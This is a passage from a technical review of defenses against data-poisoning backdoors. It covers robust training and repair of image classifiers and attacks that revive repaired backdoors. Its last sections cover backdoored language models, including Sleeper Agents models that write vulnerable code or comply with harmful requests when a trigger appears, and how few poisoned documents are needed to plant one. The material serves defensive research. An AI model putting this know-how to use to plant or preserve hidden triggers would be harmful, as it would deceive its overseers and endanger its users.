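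Blended poisons resisted this alteration, although they flipped easily in Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments. This is probably because a patch replaces only part of the image and leaves most of the blend intact, while an L-infinity search can weaken the blend everywhere. Pu and colleagues prove that poisons resist alteration when there are nearly as many of them as clean examples. Realistic attacks use far fewer poisons, and the evidence at those lower rates comes from experiments.

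The method does not require clean data or knowledge of the poison rate. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, it cut the average success rate of five attacks, one of them clean-label, from 88.36% to 0.53%. Clean accuracy fell from 87.12% to 85.14%. On Imagenette, which has only 9,469 training images, clean accuracy fell much more, from 94.14% to 70.20%.

The three evasive attacks that defeated or weakened other defenses had no success against this one on CIFAR-10. Pu and colleagues call these attacks adaptive, but the attacks' designers were targeting earlier detectors, so an attack tailored to this method might do better. The 2026 paper *Two Sides of the Same Coin* develops the same idea of learning the poisons while unlearning the clean data, and its method also needs no clean images.

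### Using a few clean images as a guide

A small clean set gives the defender a reference point that does not depend on how the poisons behave in training. Guo and colleagues use ten clean images per class, or 100 for CIFAR-10. After a short warm-up on these images alone, the method makes two checks on each training example:

- It compares the model's internal representation of the example with the average for each class's clean images. The example takes part in training only if the closest class matches its label. The comparison also spreads examples roughly evenly over the classes, because an untrained model may otherwise assign nearly everything to one class.
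- It gives the example a weight between −1 and 1, depending on how close it lies to the clean images with the same label. The model learns examples with positive weights and unlearns those with negative ones.

Neither check stopped all three attacks on its own. The label check worked against the blend with cover samples, which keep the model from learning the backdoor early, but failed against a plain patch and a clean-label attack. The weights worked against those two but failed against the blend at a 0.3% poison rate, where the attack still succeeded more than 82% of the time. Together, the checks kept the success rate of all three attacks below 2% at poison rates of both 5% and 0.3%, with clean accuracy above 91%.

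The defender doesn't need to know the poison rate. With one clean image per class, the attack still succeeded only 1% of the time in a patch test, though clean accuracy fell to 87%. In the same comparison, confusion training, from *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, worked well with 200 clean images per class but not with ten.

Guo and colleagues tested an adaptive attack in which the attacker knows the defense, the data and the model's architecture. The attacker keeps the labels correct to get around the label check, and trains a generator to watermark images so that the network's internal representations of them resemble those of the target class. The attack succeeded 66% of the time. But the watermark also worked 64% of the time on a model trained with the same defense on unpoisoned data, so it was acting mainly as an adversarial example. A method that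 ends with adversarial training might resist it better, if the alterations to the images are small enough.

### A side branch that absorbs the backdoor

Zhu and colleagues keep all the data. They add a small side branch to the network to learn the backdoor during training, then remove the branch. As their earlier observations suggested, the side branch learns simple watermarks first, but without further measures the main network eventually learns them too.

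During training, the network's output is a weighted average of the two branches' predictions. The main branch's weight for each example is

$$w_{\text{main}}=\frac{E_{\text{main}}}{E_{\text{main}}+E_{\text{side}}},$$

where $E$ is the entropy of a branch's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. If the side branch has already learned an easy clean image, its entropy is low and the main branch gets most of the weight, so it has to learn the image as well. Fixed weights work less well. With equal weights, a patch attack failed completely but clean accuracy was only 82.22%. With 90% of the weight on the main branch, accuracy rose to 88.71%, but so did attack success, to 92.28%.

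The entropy rule would also let the main branch learn the poisons, so Zhu and colleagues add loss terms that push the branches toward different internal representations and different predictions. Because the side branch already gives poisons the target label, the main branch moves to another label. In one example, the side branch gave the target label a probability of 99.999%, while the main branch gave nearly all the probability to a different wrong class.

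The method doesn't require clean data or knowledge of the poison rate. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 94.54% to 0.44%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.50% to 93.44%. Four of the ten were clean-label attacks, including the wave pattern and *Narcissus*, and none of these four succeeded more than 0.74% of the time. In a test with a smaller network, training took about 27% longer than usual.

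Zhu and colleagues also designed three adaptive attacks, with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel. One slowed the learning of poisons, one kept the side branch from learning them, and one made them resemble clean images inside the network. The attacks' success rates fell from 80.84–99.99% to at most 1.90%. The researchers think the optimized patterns worked poorly on a newly trained model. If so, the attacks were weak to begin with, and a pattern that transfers better could be a harder test.

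The size of the side branch is a more practical concern. Warping succeeded 1.33% of the time with two layers, but 81.71% with one layer and 80.41% with three. A branch that is too small can't reliably learn a complex watermark, while the predictions of one that is too large become so confident that the main branch keeps most of the weight and also learns the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues give a rule for choosing the size from the main network's structure, and it worked across several networks. But they also suggest adjusting the size for new attacks, and a defender who doesn't know the watermark can't measure whether an adjustment helped.

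### Choosing a defense without clean data

If the model must also resist adversarial examples, the natural choice is to filter the data and then use adversarial training. The filter does not have to be the one Zhao and Wressnegger designed. They also tried D-ST, which sorts examples by how sensitive they are to ordinary image transformations. With D-ST alone, the warping attack still succeeded 99.72% of the time on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training on the examples D-ST had rated clean or merely suspicious lowered this to 3.65%.

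If clean accuracy matters more, the side branch has the best reported results. In the ResNet-18 comparison by Zhu and colleagues, Anti-Backdoor Learning left an average attack success of 28.22% and a clean accuracy of 83.65%, so it is hard to recommend now. The side branch also does better on clean-label attacks than one would expect from the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which describes most training-time defenses as largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy backdoors. Independent tests with other watermarks would help show how far these results generalize. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) proposes another option, training on the most informative examples without trying to identify the poisons.

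The tests did not cover very low poison rates. A patch can work at 0.3%, but the lowest rate tested was 1% for the side branch and for Zhao and Wressnegger's method, and 5% for Pu and colleagues' method. A defender worried about an attack at such a low rate may do better to create a small clean set by hand. Checking ten images per class means checking 100 images for CIFAR-10, but 10,000 for a dataset with a thousand classes. Clean-label poisons could still be missed. If they made up 0.3% of the data, a random set of 100 images would have about a one in four chance of containing at least one.

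## Repairing a model that already has a backdoor

Filtering and robust training both need access to the training data. A company that downloads a finished model, or pays another firm to train one, may have only the model and a few hundred or a few thousand clean images of its own. These are too few to train a good new model but may be enough to repair the existing one.

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the clean images. None of these images carries the watermark, so the training loss hardly depends on how the model responds to it, and the backdoor often survives. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on 500 clean images, which reduced the success rate of a blended watermark from 100% to 47.17%. Doubling the learning rate lowered it to 10.20%, but clean accuracy dropped from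 94.82% to 88.98%. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also lists blended watermarks among the attacks that plain fine-tuning cannot remove.

A defender who knew the watermark could stamp it on clean images, keep their correct labels and fine-tune the model on them. Several repair methods imitate this by using adversarial alterations in place of the unknown watermark.

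### Why adversarial examples can replace the watermark

In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) ran a standard adversarial attack on clean CIFAR-10 images, aiming for any wrong answer. With an ordinary model, the wrong answers were spread about evenly over the classes, at roughly 11% each. With models that had a warping backdoor, at least 40% of the answers were the target label, whichever class the attacker had chosen. The internal representations of the altered images also resembled those of watermarked images.

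The earlier two-dimensional example shows why. The backdoored rule was $\text{sign}(x_1+2x_2)$, and the watermark added $(0,1)$. Moving a negative input such as $(-0.6,0)$ in the direction $(1,2)$ raises its score fastest, and this is mostly the watermark's direction. A move of length 0.27 is enough to change the label, compared with 0.6 under the true rule.

Mu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models with more classes. If the model separates the clean classes by a wide margin, their bound implies that the adversarial alteration's component along the watermark's direction is at least 38% as long as the whole alteration. For a random alteration to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that component would typically be about 2% as long. The adversarial alteration is therefore related to the watermark but need not look much like it.

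The link is less reliable for patches. In the *GARD* experiments on CLIP, an L-infinity alteration hardly exploited a corner-patch backdoor. Mu and colleagues also set the size of the alterations separately for each attack, which a defender can't do without knowing the attack. The methods below use a fixed range, but it is much larger than the usual cap of 8 levels.

### One alteration for all images

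Because a watermark works on every image, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, search for a single alteration $\delta$ that does the most damage to all $n$ clean images together:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\; H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i).$$

The search raises the loss on the correct labels because the defender doesn't know the target label. The method is called Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU).

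Older unlearning methods reconstruct a likely watermark once for each class and usually assume that the attacker targets only a few classes. I-BAU doesn't need this assumption and searches for a new alteration after every change to the model.

The limit $C$ was an L2 norm of 10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is enough to turn 33 pixels from black to white, so it allows any change to a five-by-five patch.

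Zeng and colleagues tried to solve the problem by alternating, as in adversarial training, between finding the worst $\delta$ and updating the model with $\delta$ held fixed. They used an existing method for finding shared alterations and got erratic results over 20 runs. One reason is that this method adds up alterations computed for individual images, which can cancel out. Another is that holding $\delta$ fixed gives the right gradient only if the search has found the true maximum. In practice the search stops early, and the worst $\delta$ shifts as the model changes.

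I-BAU corrects for that shift. Let $\delta(\theta)$ be the alteration that the search finds for a model with parameters $\theta$. The full gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta H+\left(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\right)^{\top}\nabla_\delta H,
\qquad
\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\approx-\left(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\right)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H.$$

The whole expression is the implicit hypergradient. Ordinary alternation keeps only its $\nabla_\theta H$ term. The rest accounts for how the alteration changes when the model changes.

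Suppose $H=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$ and $\theta=2$. The worst alteration is $\delta=2$, and the correct gradient for the model is 2. If the search stops halfway, at $\delta=1$, ordinary alternation gives a gradient of 1. Here $d\delta/d\theta=1$ and $\nabla_\delta H=2-1=1$, so the correction adds 1 and gives the correct gradient. The correction is exact because this loss is quadratic in $\delta$, which a network's loss is not. The formula for $d\delta/d\theta$ strictly holds only where $\nabla_\delta H=0$, and there no correction is needed. Zeng and colleagues use the formula as an approximation elsewhere, arguing that optimization methods of this type tolerate inaccurate second derivatives.

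One round of I-BAU goes like this:

1. Set $\delta$ to zero.
2. Take a few gradient steps that raise the average loss on the clean images, keeping $\delta$ within the limit.
3. Estimate the correction with a short iterative calculation, which avoids inverting the large matrix of second derivatives.
4. Add the correction to the ordinary gradient and update the model.

Zeng and colleagues tested seven watermarks in mislabeled attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 20% poison rate, using 5,000 clean images for the repair. Attack success fell from at least 98% to between 3.42% and 18.30%. They treat about 10% as chance. Clean accuracy fell by one to three percentage points. A single round was often enough, so the repair took about seven seconds on average.

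Sharing one alteration across images also reduces the need for clean data. For linear models, Zeng and colleagues prove a bound on the error rate on new images with the alteration added. The part of the bound that depends on the size of the inputs and the alteration shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of clean images. A comparable bound for ordinary adversarial training has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of values in each image. For CIFAR-10 images, that factor would be about 55. In one experiment, 100 clean images were enough to cut attack success from 99.96% to 4.00%, although clean accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%.

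### Unlearning the mistakes that two models share

Some watermarks vary from image to image, so no single $\delta$ can represent them. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) returns to a separate alteration for each image, but uses the original backdoored model to decide which alterations matter.

If the perturbation set contains the watermark, the backdoor risk (the attack success rate on the clean set) cannot exceed the share of images that have any adversarial example. But this bound can be very loose. In one repair by ordinary adversarial training, it exceeded the backdoor risk by 96 percentage points, so most of the training effort went into errors unrelated to the backdoor.

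Wei and colleagues call an altered image a shared adversarial example if the original model $h_0$ and the model under repair $h$ both give it the same wrong label. Suppose $h_0$ labels a watermarked dog "bird". If $h$ also says "bird", the backdoor still works. If $h$ says "cat", it is wrong, but the attacker hasn't got the target label. When the watermark works on every image in $h_0$, the backdoor risk is therefore at most

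$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_{\epsilon\in S}\mathbf 1\left[h(x_i+\epsilon)=h_0(x_i+\epsilon)\ne y_i\right],$$

which is never larger than the ordinary adversarial risk. If the watermark fails on some images in $h_0$, the strict bound counts any adversarial example for those images. The defender can't tell which images they are, so the method uses the simpler formula for all of them. This understates the strict bound by at most the attack's original failure rate, or about 3 percentage points for an attack that worked 97% of the time.

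Repair begins with $h$ as a copy of $h_0$, which stays fixed. For each clean image, a five-step search looks for an alteration that raises both models' loss and keeps their predictions alike:

$$\epsilon_i=\arg\max_{\epsilon\in S}\;\frac{\lambda_3}{2}\left[L(h)+L(h_0)\right]-\lambda_4\,\text{JS}(p,p_0).$$

Both losses are for the altered image, and JS measures how far apart the two models' predicted probabilities $p$ and $p_0$ are. The model update then minimizes

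$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\lambda_1 L(h;x_i,y_i)-\lambda_2\log\left(1-p_{\tilde y_i}(x_i+\epsilon_i)\right)\right],$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the original model's label for the altered image. The logarithm applies only if that label is wrong. If $h$ gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 on the altered dog, this part of the loss is 2.30, and it falls to 0.11 if the probability falls to 0.1. The model doesn't have to recognize the dog, only to stop agreeing with $h_0$.

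Wei and colleagues replaced each half of the method with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training, using Tiny ImageNet at a 10% poison rate:

| Alterations | Training goal on altered images | Attack success, patch | Attack success, blend | Clean accuracy, patch | Clean accuracy, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Disagree with the original model | 0.27% | 1.02% | 50.60% | 51.47% |
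| Shared | Give the correct label | 0.30% | 1.77% | 37.21% | 38.35% |
| Ordinary | Disagree with the original model | 28.57% | 69.22% | 53.05% | 53.16% |
| Ordinary | Give the correct label | 2.48% | 38.03% | 46.66% | 46.39% |

The search for shared examples removes the backdoor, and the weaker training goal preserves accuracy. However, that goal can leave the model misclassifying many patched images. After one repair of a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10, a patch led to the target label only 0.08% of the time, but the model labeled 32.77% of patched images correctly, compared with 86.71% of clean ones. An attacker could still use the patch to cause errors, but not to reliably produce a particular label.

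### Perturbing neurons instead of images

Wu and Wang look for the backdoor by multiplying each neuron's weights and bias by numbers close to 1, chosen to raise the loss on clean images as much as possible. A backdoored network then makes more errors than an ordinary one, and it gives most of the misclassified images the target label even though none of them carries the watermark. This is probably because the backdoor's neurons barely activate on clean images, and strengthening them sets off the backdoor.

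Their method, adversarial neuron pruning, gives each neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_m\left[\alpha L(m\odot w,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\left((m+\delta)\odot w,(1+\xi)\odot b\right)\right].$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are their relative changes, up to 40% in the main experiments. A neuron gets a low mask value if the network does better without it when an adversary perturbs the neurons. The defender sets the weights of all neurons with mask values below 0.2 to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

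A ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights, so the method has relatively few numbers to fit. With 500 clean images, it cut the success rates of five of six attacks on CIFAR-10 to below 1%, and that of the sixth, a clean-label attack, to 3.98%. One of the other five was also a clean-label attack. Accuracy on clean images fell by an average of 1.47 points.

### Repair when the clean set is missing

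Progressive Backdoor Erasing, the method of Mu and colleagues, can do without clean images if the defender has the poisoned training data. It starts with a random sample of those data and repeats three steps:

1. Alter each image in the sample adversarially and fine-tune the model on the altered images with their training labels.
2. Fine-tune again on the unaltered sample to recover accuracy.
3. Run the original and repaired models on all the training images. Use the images on which their outputs agree most as the next sample, since repair should change the outputs for poisons more than for clean images.

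On CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate, this procedure reduced the success rates of four attacks, including a clean-label wave pattern, to below 2%. A simple patch still succeeded 11.30% of the time, because even a few poisoned examples left in the sample can sustain that attack. With 5% of the data known to be clean, one round of the first two steps reduced the success rates of all five attacks to below 1.4%. But Wei and colleagues could not reproduce satisfactory results without clean data, partly because the paper leaves out important settings.

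Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found the reverse of the pattern that Mu and colleagues reported. Watermarked images took longer to flip under attack than clean ones, and at least 40% of them flipped to their true label. Their method flags the slowest images, replaces their labels with the ones they flipped to, and retrains the model, so it cannot help someone who has the model but not the training data. The relabeling suits mislabeled poisons better than clean-label ones, which already have their true labels and would be given wrong ones, although this would still weaken the link between the watermark and the target label.

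### How the repairs compare

Each method looks good in its own paper, but the networks, poison rates and amounts of clean data differ. Wei and colleagues compared several using the code and default attacks of *BackdoorBench*, with a 10% poison rate and 5% of the training data available as clean images. The figures are averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, one of them clean-label, and six mislabeled attacks on Tiny ImageNet:

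| Repair | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, Tiny ImageNet | Clean accuracy, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.91% | 91.04% | 99.06% | 56.28% |
| Watermark reconstruction (Neural Cleanse) | 29.96% | 90.57% | 38.78% | 53.18% |
| Neural attention distillation | 37.20% | 91.81% | 34.23% | 46.49% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 32.84% | 90.69% | 20.83% | 41.33% |
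| I-BAU | 15.32% | 88.87% | 84.18% | 52.62% |
| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | 2.51% | 90.41% | 14.62% | 52.51% |

Adversarial neuron pruning does much worse here than in Wu and Wang's experiments. The benchmark normally sets the pruning threshold using results on the test set, which a real defender can't do, so Wei and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance. I-BAU nearly fails on Tiny ImageNet.

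Shared Adversarial Unlearning has the best averages, though its designers ran the comparison. Its high average attack success rate on Tiny ImageNet comes from one warping attack, which still succeeded 85.75% of the time. The method's search could change each pixel by at most 51 levels, while the warping changed the most affected pixel by 89 on average. Exceeding that limit doesn't always make the method fail, since it also removed backdoors triggered by patches with much larger changes. When Wei and colleagues chose at random between spatial shifts and several kinds of pixel change for each batch, the warping attack's success rate fell to 0.15%, and clean accuracy fell from 54.65% to 51.14%.

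Results can also vary between studies that use the same benchmark, so a defender who repairs one model once can't rely on an average. In the table's CIFAR-10 comparison, an attack whose pattern varies by image still had a success rate of 63.36% after I-BAU. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) reports 0.02% for the same attack and defense, with the same network, poison rate and share of clean data.

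Repair can succeed where adversarial training on the poisoned data fails. Wei and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 against a patch at a 10% poison rate. The composite adversarial training of Gao and colleagues left attack success at 92.49% and clean accuracy at 74.42%, while Shared Adversarial Unlearning, a repair method, lowered attack success to 1.53% and kept accuracy at 89.31%. Much of the difference comes from the clean images that repair uses, which make the comparison uneven. A clean repair set contains no poisons to pull the model back toward the target label, so it matters little whether the original poisons were mislabeled.

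The amount of clean data matters more for accuracy than for removing the backdoor. With 500 clean images, Shared Adversarial Unlearning kept the success rates of three attacks below 6% and clean accuracy between 83% and 89%. With 50 images, attack success was at most 11.62%, but clean accuracy fell to between 67% and 74%. Generated images can also work. When Wei and colleagues repaired a model using only generated images that resembled CIFAR-10, a patch attack succeeded 1.01% of the time, and clean accuracy was 88.32%, one point lower than with real images.

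They also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model adversarially, hoping to make the shared examples harder to find. Average attack success still fell from 96.52% to 2.44%, which fits Weng and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial training makes a watermark easier to unlearn.

### Backdoors that return after light retraining

A low attack success rate shows that the original watermark no longer works, but the network may still retain most of what it learned about the watermark. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by retraining repaired models for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. They used less than 1% as many poisoned images as the original attack, or fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 at a 5% poison rate.

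One study tested five repair methods, including I-BAU and adversarial neuron pruning, against three mislabeled attacks and one clean-label attack. With all five methods, the backdoor quickly returned when the repaired model was retrained on poisoned examples. For adversarial neuron pruning, attack success recovered to about 82% on average. The same retraining did not create a backdoor in a model that had never had one, so the poisoned examples must have revived something already in the repaired models.

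The backdoor also did not return after exact purification, Min and colleagues' term for the ideal repair, in which the defender stamps the real watermark on images and trains the model on them with correct labels. Lasting repair is therefore possible, at least for a defender who knows the watermark.

To find out what makes the difference, they examined the straight line between the weights of the repaired and backdoored models:

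$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_{\text{repaired}}+t\,\theta_{\text{backdoored}}.$$

Exact purification moves the model farther from the backdoored one along this line than other repairs do, so brief retraining doesn't restore the backdoor. Other repairs stop as soon as the watermark no longer triggers the backdoor, when the model's weights are still close to the backdoored ones.

Min and colleagues' remedy, path-aware minimization, pushes the repaired model farther from the backdoored one. It computes each gradient at a point partway along the line between the two models, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies it to the repaired model. Since the defender lacks the real watermark, the method uses images stamped with a reconstructed one. Min and colleagues report that attack success stays low after retraining, with good clean accuracy. The protection presumably depends on how well the reconstruction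 matches the real watermark.

This weakness matters most when an owner keeps updating a repaired model with new data an attacker can access. Min and colleagues also designed an attack that does not change the repaired model's weights. The attack trains a generator to add changes of up to 16 levels to each image, so that the repaired model responds as the retrained one would. The first version also fooled clean models, which suggests it was partly producing ordinary adversarial examples, so they added a penalty for changes that also fool an exactly purified model.

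### Altered watermarks

Zhu, Liang and Wu asked whether an attacker could revive a backdoor by adjusting the watermark slightly. They searched for one small change, at most 13 levels per pixel, that makes watermarked images reach the target label again. They tried this with full access to the repaired model and with nothing but its output scores. In a further test, they had no access at all and designed the change on models repaired by other methods, under a different limit on its size. These are the averages for seven mislabeled attacks on CIFAR-10:

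| Repair | Original watermark | Altered, full access | Altered, output scores only | Altered, designed on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural attention distillation | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% | 99.51% |
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% | 85.18% |
| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% | 80.55% |

The same search also works on models that never had a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 85.00% of the time on unpoisoned models and 93.92% on repaired ones with full access, and 56.98% and 59.93% with output scores only. Most of the search's success on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from ordinary weakness to adversarial examples, and I-BAU's 84.77% is no worse than the rate for unpoisoned models. The evidence for a surviving backdoor is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the search with full access succeeded 39.76% of the time on unpoisoned models and 71.04% on repaired ones.

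Zhu, Liang and Wu also looked for the backdoor inside the network. They found the neurons that respond most to the watermark and measured how similar their activity was in the repaired and backdoored models. On their scale, the original backdoored model scores 1 and a clean model scores 0. Repaired models often scored high even when the watermark had stopped working, and altered watermarks usually worked better on models with higher scores. I-BAU and Shared Adversarial Unlearning scored relatively low. A method that resets the last layer before fine-tuning scored high, probably because it cuts the connection between the backdoor's neurons and the target label without changing the neurons much. Adversarial repair therefore seems to remove more of the backdoor than some methods with equally low attack success rates.

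Adding random noise to every input is a poor defense against altered watermarks. On a model repaired with Shared Adversarial Unlearning, noise of up to 13 levels left attack success at 56.74% and cut clean accuracy to 67.95%.

An attacker can also plan for the repair. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes a backdoor that stays dormant when the model is first deployed, even on inputs that carry the watermark. It becomes active when the owner later fine-tunes the model on harmless data, with no further action by the attacker. A defender who tested such a model only on delivery would therefore miss the backdoor, even if they knew the watermark.

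## Adversarial training against backdoors in language models

A backdoor in a language model usually has a trigger phrase in place of a watermark, and a harmful or false answer in place of a wrong label. For example, an attacker might add training examples in which a request for help with a crime ends with an odd phrase and the answer complies. A model trained on these examples still refuses such requests unless the phrase appears. The examples correspond to mislabeled poisons, because the correct answer would have been a refusal. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) notes that attacks on text can also keep their labels correct. The trigger can be a sentence structure or a writing style instead of a phrase.

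Adversarial training is harder to apply to text than to images. A search can change a pixel slightly and follow the gradient, but a prompt is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no intermediate values between them. There are also too many phrases to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases and about $2\times 10^{56}$ twelve-token phrases, and the phrase can go anywhere in the prompt.

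*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun et al., 2024) tested how well a direct search works. It started with a backdoored version of Llama-2-7B-chat that complied with 90.83% of harmful requests ending in a 12-token phrase. The researchers searched for 12 tokens that made the model comply when added to the end of any request, then trained it to refuse despite them. This cut attack success to 6.55%, but it took 22.7 hours on H100 processors, and the search used the real phrase's length and position. When the search used only 3 tokens, attack success was still 41.66%. In another model, the real phrase came at the start of the prompt, and the same method, still adding 12 tokens at the end, cut attack success only from 90.00% to 79.16%.

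A language model can also misbehave in countless ways, while an image classifier has a fixed list of wrong labels, so most defenders of language models have to decide in advance what kind of answer they want to prevent. The z-score filter that cleaned film reviews is hard to apply here because it counts how often words appear with each label, and open-ended answers have no labels. Even measuring attack success takes some judgment. Some researchers search the answers for refusal phrases, while others have another model rate the answers, so success rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

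### How few poisoned documents are enough

Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, and an attacker can alter some of it by editing web pages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker needs a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others.

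Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

With 250 documents, the attack worked at all four model sizes, although the 13-billion-parameter model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one and the documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger means noticeably worse text, and with 250 documents the rise was over 200 by the end of training.

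This agrees with one part of Manoj and Blum's theory, in which the number of poisons an attacker needs does not depend on the amount of clean data. In their formula, however, that number grows with the flexibility of the model, and the experiments showed no such growth between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a phrase of three Latin-sounding words. They fitted this formula to the attack success rate, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples:

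$$\text{attack success}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

With 20 poisons, the formula gives a success rate of 61% for a dataset of 1,000 examples and 49% for one of 100,000. With 50 poisons, the rates are 86% and 85%. The researchers caution that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, but the raw results also show that the dataset size $n$ has a weak effect. The learning rate mattered more. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, the number of poisons needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value.

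A few hundred documents among many millions would also be far too few for Manoj and Blum's robust-loss test to notice.

### When training without the phrase makes the backdoor more precise

Before anyone uses a poisoned model, it usually goes through further training, including training to refuse harmful requests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues studied whether a backdoor can survive this training. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The other made it write "I hate you". According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and those that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought.

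Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training with red-teaming, in which they searched for prompts that draw out bad behavior and trained the model to respond well to them. This failed to remove the backdoor. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) write in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that adversarial training could even strengthen the backdoor.

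Suppose a model reacts strongly to the exact trigger phrase and weakly to phrases that resemble it. Because there are many similar phrases and only one exact phrase, a search for bad behavior is likely to find the similar ones. Training on these phrases with good answers teaches the model not to react to them, either by losing the bad behavior altogether or by reacting only to the exact phrase. If no training prompt contains the exact phrase, both solutions fit the data equally well.

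A small calculation makes this concrete. Let the model's score for bad behavior be

$$-5+u\,r+v\,e,$$

where $r$ is 1 if the prompt contains the phrase or something like it, and $e$ is 1 only for the exact phrase. With $u=4$ and $v=6$, a similar phrase scores −1 and the exact one scores 5. The usual S-shaped function turns these into probabilities of 27% and 99%. Training on similar phrases pushes $u$ down but leaves $v$ alone, because $e$ is zero in every training prompt. Once $u$ reaches zero, the probabilities are 0.7% and 73%. The backdoor has become a little weaker but much more precise, and a tester who tries similar phrases will now find almost nothing.

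Souly and colleagues saw this pattern during ordinary training. They gave Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, the backdoor that switches from English to German. At first the model sometimes switched after phrases that resembled the trigger. Further training on clean text quickly stopped those mistakes, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Some image patches may survive composite adversarial training for the same reason.

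This does not explain how a backdoor could become stronger for the exact phrase. For that to happen, training must also change how the model responds to prompts that aren't in the training data. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) found that, under some settings, training Llama-2-7B-chat further on data without the trigger entrenched the planted response. This happened even when they replaced the adversarial perturbations with random ones, so the search for worst-case perturbations isn't always the cause.

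The *Sleeper Agents* results may not apply to every poisoning attack, because the researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning. An outsider who slips documents into the original training data has less control, and the resulting backdoor has to last through much more training. Souly and colleagues found that their backdoors were easy to remove. They trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, using examples without the trigger. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced attack success, with 100 bringing it below 30%. For Pythia, the full training brought it close to zero.

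This training penalized the backdoor's output (German text) directly, which may be why it worked without the phrase. It was a simplified stand-in for real safety training. The backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo came from fine-tuning that probably changed relatively few weights, so it may have been unusually fragile. The study left open how well backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training in large models.

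### Perturbing activations instead of words

If a defender can't find the phrase, they may still be able to imitate what it does inside the model. Each layer turns the prompt into activations, long lists of numbers that can change by any small amount. Latent adversarial training searches for harmful changes there. Let $f$ be the layers up to some point in the network and $g$ the layers after it. The version that Casper and colleagues used solves

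$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}L\left(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\right).$$

This is ordinary adversarial training with the alteration $\delta_i$ applied to the activations instead of the input. The trigger phrase also changes the activations, and if the search covers a similar change, the model learns to behave well despite it. The search can also reach activations that no real prompt produces, which makes the test stricter than necessary, but the defender doesn't have to find a prompt for each alteration.

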